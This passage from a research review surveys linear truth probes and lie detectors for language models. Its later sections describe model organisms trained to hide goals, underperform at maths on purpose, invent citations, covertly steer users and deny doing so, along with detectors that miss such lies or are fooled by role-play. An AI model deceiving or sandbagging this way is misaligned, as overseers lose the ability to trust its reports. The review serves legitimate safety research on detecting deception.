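The direction learned from merely likely text, in the last row of the table, also had a large effect, which is puzzling. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood nearly coincide for plain Spanish statements. If so, the test cannot cleanly separate their effects. Negated statements would have made a better test. The experiment also shows that the model uses the direction when asked for a verdict, but not whether it does so otherwise. *Truth-value judgment in language models* provides some evidence of wider use.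 In its experiments, a statement's position along a truth direction partly determined the positions of later statements.

These experiments also don't separate "true" from "commonly believed". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people in a particular era believed was nearly at right angles to a truth probe. This suggests models can represent the two separately, but beliefs from another era are not the same as common beliefs today.

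### A second direction for negated sentences

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the negation failure with two directions. Truth has the same effect on the first whether or not a sentence contains "not". Its effect on the second reverses when the sentence is negated. With invented values of +1 and −1, the activations look like this:

| Sentence | True? | General direction | Reversing direction | Score (general + 2 × reversing) |
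| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | yes | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Hamburg is the capital of Germany | no | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | no | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The two directions always agree on sentences without "not", so a probe trained only on such sentences can use any mixture of the two directions. A probe that gives the reversing direction twice the weight of the general one gets the first two sentences right but scores the negated sentence as true. Training on sentences with and without "not" fixes this, because only the general direction works for both.

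In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found the same pattern in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction learned from sentences without "not" had an AUROC of 0.981 on new sentences of that kind but 0.079 on negated ones, where it almost always scored false sentences above true ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated sentences.

The general truth direction may be a combination of other features rather than a single feature of the model. Bürger said this could not be ruled out when a reader of a summary of *Truth is Universal* asked about it. The direction had worked on new topics and new types of statement, but a combination could still fail on texts where one of its component features has the reverse relationship to truth.

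### Facts the model has to work out

Bürger and colleagues based their analysis on one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked almost all negated ones backwards. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers the general direction dominated, and the probe also worked on negated statements.

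The two-direction account therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposed at first but aligned in later layers. But this does not fully explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, which should be past that stage. The older model or the messier statements may be the reason.

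Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements. To judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", a model needs only familiar facts, but it also has to count. A probe trained on such five-city lists had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on two-city lists, which a model can judge without counting, reached only 0.57 on the longer lists. In arithmetic, probes worked well on sums with one operation, but a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

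These results limit the claim of a general truth direction, but they do not show that the model knows the answers and stores them elsewhere. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the harder questions. A model that has to judge a three-step sum without writing out the steps may have no answer to represent. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the results.

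The truth direction can change with the wording around a statement. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact turned the direction almost at right angles to its previous position. Yet such instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to facts about cities, with probes trained on two-operation sums reaching 0.96. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier.

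### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty, using statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or by common ethical standards. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind generally worked on the others. This is evidence against the idea that the probes detect truth about the real world, because "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in this data. The shared feature may be closer to "correct by the standard that applies here".

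The same probes were barely better than guessing on two other datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One dataset tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. But some of these answers may not have been lies. An expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its mind, and a probe for belief should not flag an answer the model believes.

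In the other dataset, true and false statements followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The labels counted the true statements as lies because they broke with the role, although they are not lies by the usual definition. On these labels, a probe that ranked statements by their literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked whether a statement fitted the role would have an AUROC near 1. The actual AUROC was 0.55, which suggests that the instruction disrupted whatever the probes had learned to detect.

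Chat training seems to have made sycophancy harder to detect with ordinary truth probes. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth, the AUROC on sycophancy was 0.74 for the original 70-billion-parameter model but 0.62 for the version trained to chat. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on a single dataset may miss them. They also removed several general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Some of these new probes worked on one kind of truth but were near chance on the others. In Ying and colleagues' account, a single model has truth directions that range from general to specific.

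Joint training can succeed even if the model has no general representation of truth, so its success is limited evidence for one. Suppose one number tracks truth for geography and is always zero for arithmetic, while another tracks truth for arithmetic and is always zero for geography. Their sum separates true from false in both subjects. A probe can easily form such a sum because it has thousands of numbers per token to combine. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

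Conversely, two probes can be nearly at right angles and still give similar results, because much of the angle can come from directions along which the activations hardly change. The ordinary angle between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, while a measure that gave more weight to the directions along which test activations vary explained 98%. That closer fit is partly true by definition, because the weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

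### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding truth directions to its activations as it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the natural logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, equivalent to multiplying the ratio by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively.

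If general directions are only sums of specific ones, that could explain why they are good for reading truth but poor for changing answers. But the general direction also included sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The test also differs from Marks and Tegmark's, and a model could use a direction to judge a statement it has read without using it to choose an answer.

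The gap between reading and steering also appears for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between the difference in means and a version adjusted for covariance, as in the formula for logistic regression. They set the strength of each push so that all of them disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best along directions closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A weak steering effect from the most accurate probe is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use a representation of truth at all.

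*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a linear probe could perfectly identify the truth from a model's activations, but small pushes along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials. The model never answered truthfully in these trials without the pushes either, so the test could detect only an increase in truthful answers, and small pushes may have been too weak to cause one.

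These findings bear on two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for beliefs, uniformity and use. The evidence for uniformity is good for simple facts, but weaker for statements that require several steps and for answers given under social pressure. Training on more subjects helps, but requires correct labels. The evidence for use is strongest when the model has to label statements as true or false. The evidence that a single direction guides its answers in general is much weaker.

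Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards with linear probes and reached a more favourable conclusion. In large models, the probes were highly accurate, and steering along their directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across subjects, which fits the results of Ying and colleagues but leaves open whether those directions are combinations. Coherence was only moderate. Results were best for individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

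## Can a model's honesty be checked from its internal activations?

A truth probe's score is not enough to show whether a model is lying. A low score on a statement the model wrote can have explanations other than that the model represents the statement as false, and a high score does not rule out deception.

A probe meant to check honesty may track truth instead of belief, in which case it would flag a model that sincerely repeats a popular misconception. A probe that had learned to detect common opinion would miss any lie that most people believe. The belief a probe detects may also belong to a character the model is playing, as Farquhar and colleagues argued about some CCS probes. A model can also mislead people with true statements.

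### Deceiving without lying

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) illustrates this last problem with an American court case. An examiner asked a witness, Mr Bronston, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich for about six months. His answer was true but falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

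To test whether models can mislead without saying anything false, Berger put together 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippopotamuses eat was about the medium-sized prey of African predators. Berger told three small models to choose the misleading answers and showed them two examples. Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it 22 times, less often than random guessing would.

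Berger then applied truth probes to all the answers. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Probe's training data | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single statements | 79–84% | 47–57% | 18–28% |
| Statements as answers in a dialogue | 65–84% | 64–82% | 5–19% |

Training on dialogues narrowed the gap, and Berger suggests that these probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness as well as truth. They may also just detect answers that don't fit the question, such as a remark about predators in reply to a question about hippos. Berger acknowledges that the models were instructed to choose from a list, which may have little to do with deceiving anyone.

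*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises the possibility of getting round the problem by questioning the model afterwards and applying the detector to its replies. A model that had misled someone with a true statement would then have to admit it, evade the question or lie. But this only helps if the detector recognises lies, which is hard to test.

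### Why test cases are hard to label

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they can confidently label as honest or lies. To label them, they must know what the model believed when it made each statement, which is much of what the detector is supposed to find out. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such examples for the strategic deception that worries people most.

Some apparent lies may be reflexes. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without thinking about what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the other players believe. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, the model is probably more like the opossum. To tell the difference, they would have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

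Other apparent lies may be fiction. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions in which the agent snapped to attention before giving false assurances. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model may have taken the prompt as a request for a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of whoever wrote such a prompt, it very often answered AI safety researcher.

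A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very difficult to make it drop the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini came to believe that it was Qwen, saying so was an honest mistake. The usual check is to ask the same question without pressure to lie. That check would wrongly label the claim a lie, because it depends on the belief being the same in both contexts.

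Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model writes "I should deny this", researchers can label its denial a lie with little doubt. But if every lie in a test comes with reasoning like this, the test can't show whether a probe would catch a lie without it, because the probe might respond only to text about deceiving.

### Lies on instruction

The simplest way to get lies from a model is to tell it to lie about facts it knows. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a linear probe on activations from paired instructions to be honest or dishonest, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%.

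That figure was too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code. The method scores each response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the score that only 1% of honest responses exceed. The code instead pooled individual token scores from all the responses and took the threshold from those. With the correct threshold, the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

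For their own test, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, for example through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They ran this on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters and compared four detectors:

- the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues
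- a new "did-you-lie" probe, which asks the model whether it just lied and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answer to 50 unrelated questions
- a second language model that reads the whole transcript, including the written reasoning, and judges whether the first one lied

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging. But some of the role-play prompts may have changed what the models believed, so Cooney and colleagues treat the test mainly as a way to compare detectors.

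### Lies learned in training

A more worrying case is a model that has acquired a hidden goal in training and conceals it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour, and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly hiding. They therefore trained 13 new ones, covering seven behaviours on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The behaviours included doing badly at maths on purpose, but only in English, and inventing citations in answers about AI safety.

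To make each organism, they described the behaviour in a prompt, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, and had another model correct them slightly. They then trained the model on the corrected responses without the prompt. One organism treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses the feminine "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the gender but should deny knowing, and its answer denies it.

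Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They had trained the models on such reasoning, so it might not have reflected what the models computed. They therefore also tried new tasks where the belief mattered indirectly. The gender organisms based on the older Qwen acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%. On 94% of new problems, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

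The detectors did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies. The table shows medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it leaves unflagged, at a fixed threshold. A detector that flagged 5% of lies and left 99% of honest statements unflagged would score 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its AUROC could still be 0.75 if lies tended to score higher than honest statements, even though most fell below the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, which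 was far too strict for the organisms' denials.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the gender behaviour through a prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still performed at chance, so it probably cannot detect this kind of lie. The did-you-lie probe reached 0.85 in the same test, which suggests that it failed on the organisms because the behaviour had been trained into them. The language model that read the written reasoning did best on the organisms, at 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had chosen lies that were visible in the reasoning.

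Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detection. The weak hope is that detectors will be one auditing tool among several, useful even if they respond to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about belief, for example that there is at least a 95% chance a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods fall well short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible. Even the better results may not hold for a model trained against the detector.

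### Larger probes and more data

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reported better results in *Telling FIBS*, partly on the same organisms. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In most of the false transcripts, the assistant contradicts something earlier in the conversation. For example, it gives a wrong answer and then says yes when the user asks whether the answer was accurate. Researchers can label such cases without knowing anything about a particular model's beliefs. The largest probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange.

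Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether these probes could catch lies that the transcript does not reveal. In one test, they took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times, then added an answer key pointing to a different answer. They counted a switch as deceptive. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the largest probe had an AUROC close to 1. At a fixed threshold, it caught between 53% and 97% of the switches in these and three other large models, with a false alarm rate of at most 7%. However, an answer key is evidence, so a model that follows one may have changed its mind, like the models that deferred to an expert in Ying and colleagues' sycophancy test. The researchers also asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, so the probe may only have detected that the key had an effect.

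Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But another language model labeled the answers by judging whether each was false, which does not establish that the tested model believed otherwise. A model that had learned the official account in training might repeat it honestly. The test also left out the 81 to 92% of answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive.

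The hidden-goal test gives better evidence of belief. It used seven of the institute's organisms and a new one, and each was asked about a goal it had and goals it did not. The written denials could look the same, but only denials of the model's own goal were lies. With the written reasoning removed, the largest probe had an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms. The AUROC was 81% and 83% on the two gender organisms and 63% on the one that underperforms at maths.

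Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the maths organism may not have believed it had a hidden goal in that context. When they put an example of its behaviour earlier in the conversation, the detector's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. But they had kept only lies in which the written reasoning revealed the goal, which is a reason to be cautious about this explanation. If researchers can explain away a miss by saying the model lacked the belief, it is hard to see what would count as a failure of the detector.

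A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the largest probe, so the probe's success on these organisms is weak evidence that a complex reading of the activations is needed. However, each method did better on some organisms than the other. With false alarms limited to 2%, the probe caught 42% of the lies of an organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, while the simpler method caught 7%. For an organism that promotes itself, the probe caught 17% and the simpler method caught 43%. Using both might therefore catch more lies than using either alone.

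At the same 2% limit, the median share of lies caught was 40% for the probe and 39% for the leaning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden goal (an invented figure), and it denies having it. With the probe's figures, the chance after the reading is:

- if the probe flags the denial: (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 69%
- if it does not: (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 6%

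A flag would be a good reason to investigate, which supports the weak hope. But without a flag, the chance only falls from 10% to about 6%, which is far from what the strong hope requires.

### Why the two studies differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how the two groups measured success. The institute's most striking figures depend on a fixed threshold, while FAR.AI's are AUROCs. On the seven shared organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe and 0.94 for their own. They left the written reasoning in for this comparison, and it mentions the goal, so their probe may have responded partly to those mentions.

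Probe design also matters. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple linear probes on the same large dataset, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Design therefore explains about half of the gap between the two studies at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The rest could come from the training data, since the institute trained its probe only on questions about which country a city is in. It could also come from the questions, the honest answers used for comparison, or the models, since FAR.AI used only the newer Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues have not separated these factors.

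### Beliefs that depend on the role

A probe's reading can depend heavily on the role a model is playing, as it did with FAR.AI's own model organism. When its prompt says the user is a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. When the prompt says the user is on the free tier, it behaves like an ordinary model. The probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 99.7% for business customers and 75% for free users. With false alarms limited to 2%, it flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users.

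The probe may well be right in both cases, because the model has no goal to hide from a free user. But an auditor who tested only the free version would find almost nothing, even though the same model deceives other customers. To rule out a hidden goal, the auditor would have to test the model in the role where it would have one.

Ordinary role-play seems to leave a model's representation of truth mostly intact. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested Llama-3.3-70B playing historical figures such as Darwin. It scored statements on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character added only 0.05 to the scores of beliefs that were accepted in the character's time but are now known to be false. When challenged, the model defended such beliefs just 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character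 training added 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model malicious in general, added 0.28 to the scores of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities.

Those statements were in the user's message, so the model had not written them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers that three models wrote either as ordinary assistants or as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is unusual because a model playing a flat-earther on request need not be deceiving anyone, but they argue that the user sees the same falsehood either way.

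Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on Llama-3.3-70B, and most seemed to do well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers all followed a character prompt and the true ones did not, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the did-you-lie probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually rated the true answer as more likely to be the lie.

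One reason may be that the probes had learned to detect obedience. In another test, the model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate answers like "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction, as more truthful than answers like "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on basic facts, including examples in which the prompt demanded wrong answers, so that truth and obedience conflicted. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character prompt. Obedience is probably not the only confounder, because on Gemma 4 the did-you-lie probe passed the bracket test but scored only 0.17 on the character test.

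### Separating knowledge from wording

A false "I don't know" is especially hard to detect, because it can be word for word the same as an honest one. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested two directions on such denials. They found a persona direction by subtracting the average activations of honest characters from those of deceptive ones. They found a knowledge direction by comparing 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question so that the two sets would not differ in the wording of the reply.

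The persona directions mostly tracked the wording of the replies. One built from characters who deny or admit knowledge flagged 88% of Llama's false denials but also 95% of its honest ones. On denials with identical wording, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral. Random directions reached up to 0.73 and 0.76, because the lies and honest denials answered different questions. The knowledge direction narrowly beat random ones on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test.

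Al Zami and colleagues also tested their six detectors across a wider range of datasets, allowing each to flag at most 1% of honest answers as lies. None of the detectors caught as many as half of the lies on any of the four models.
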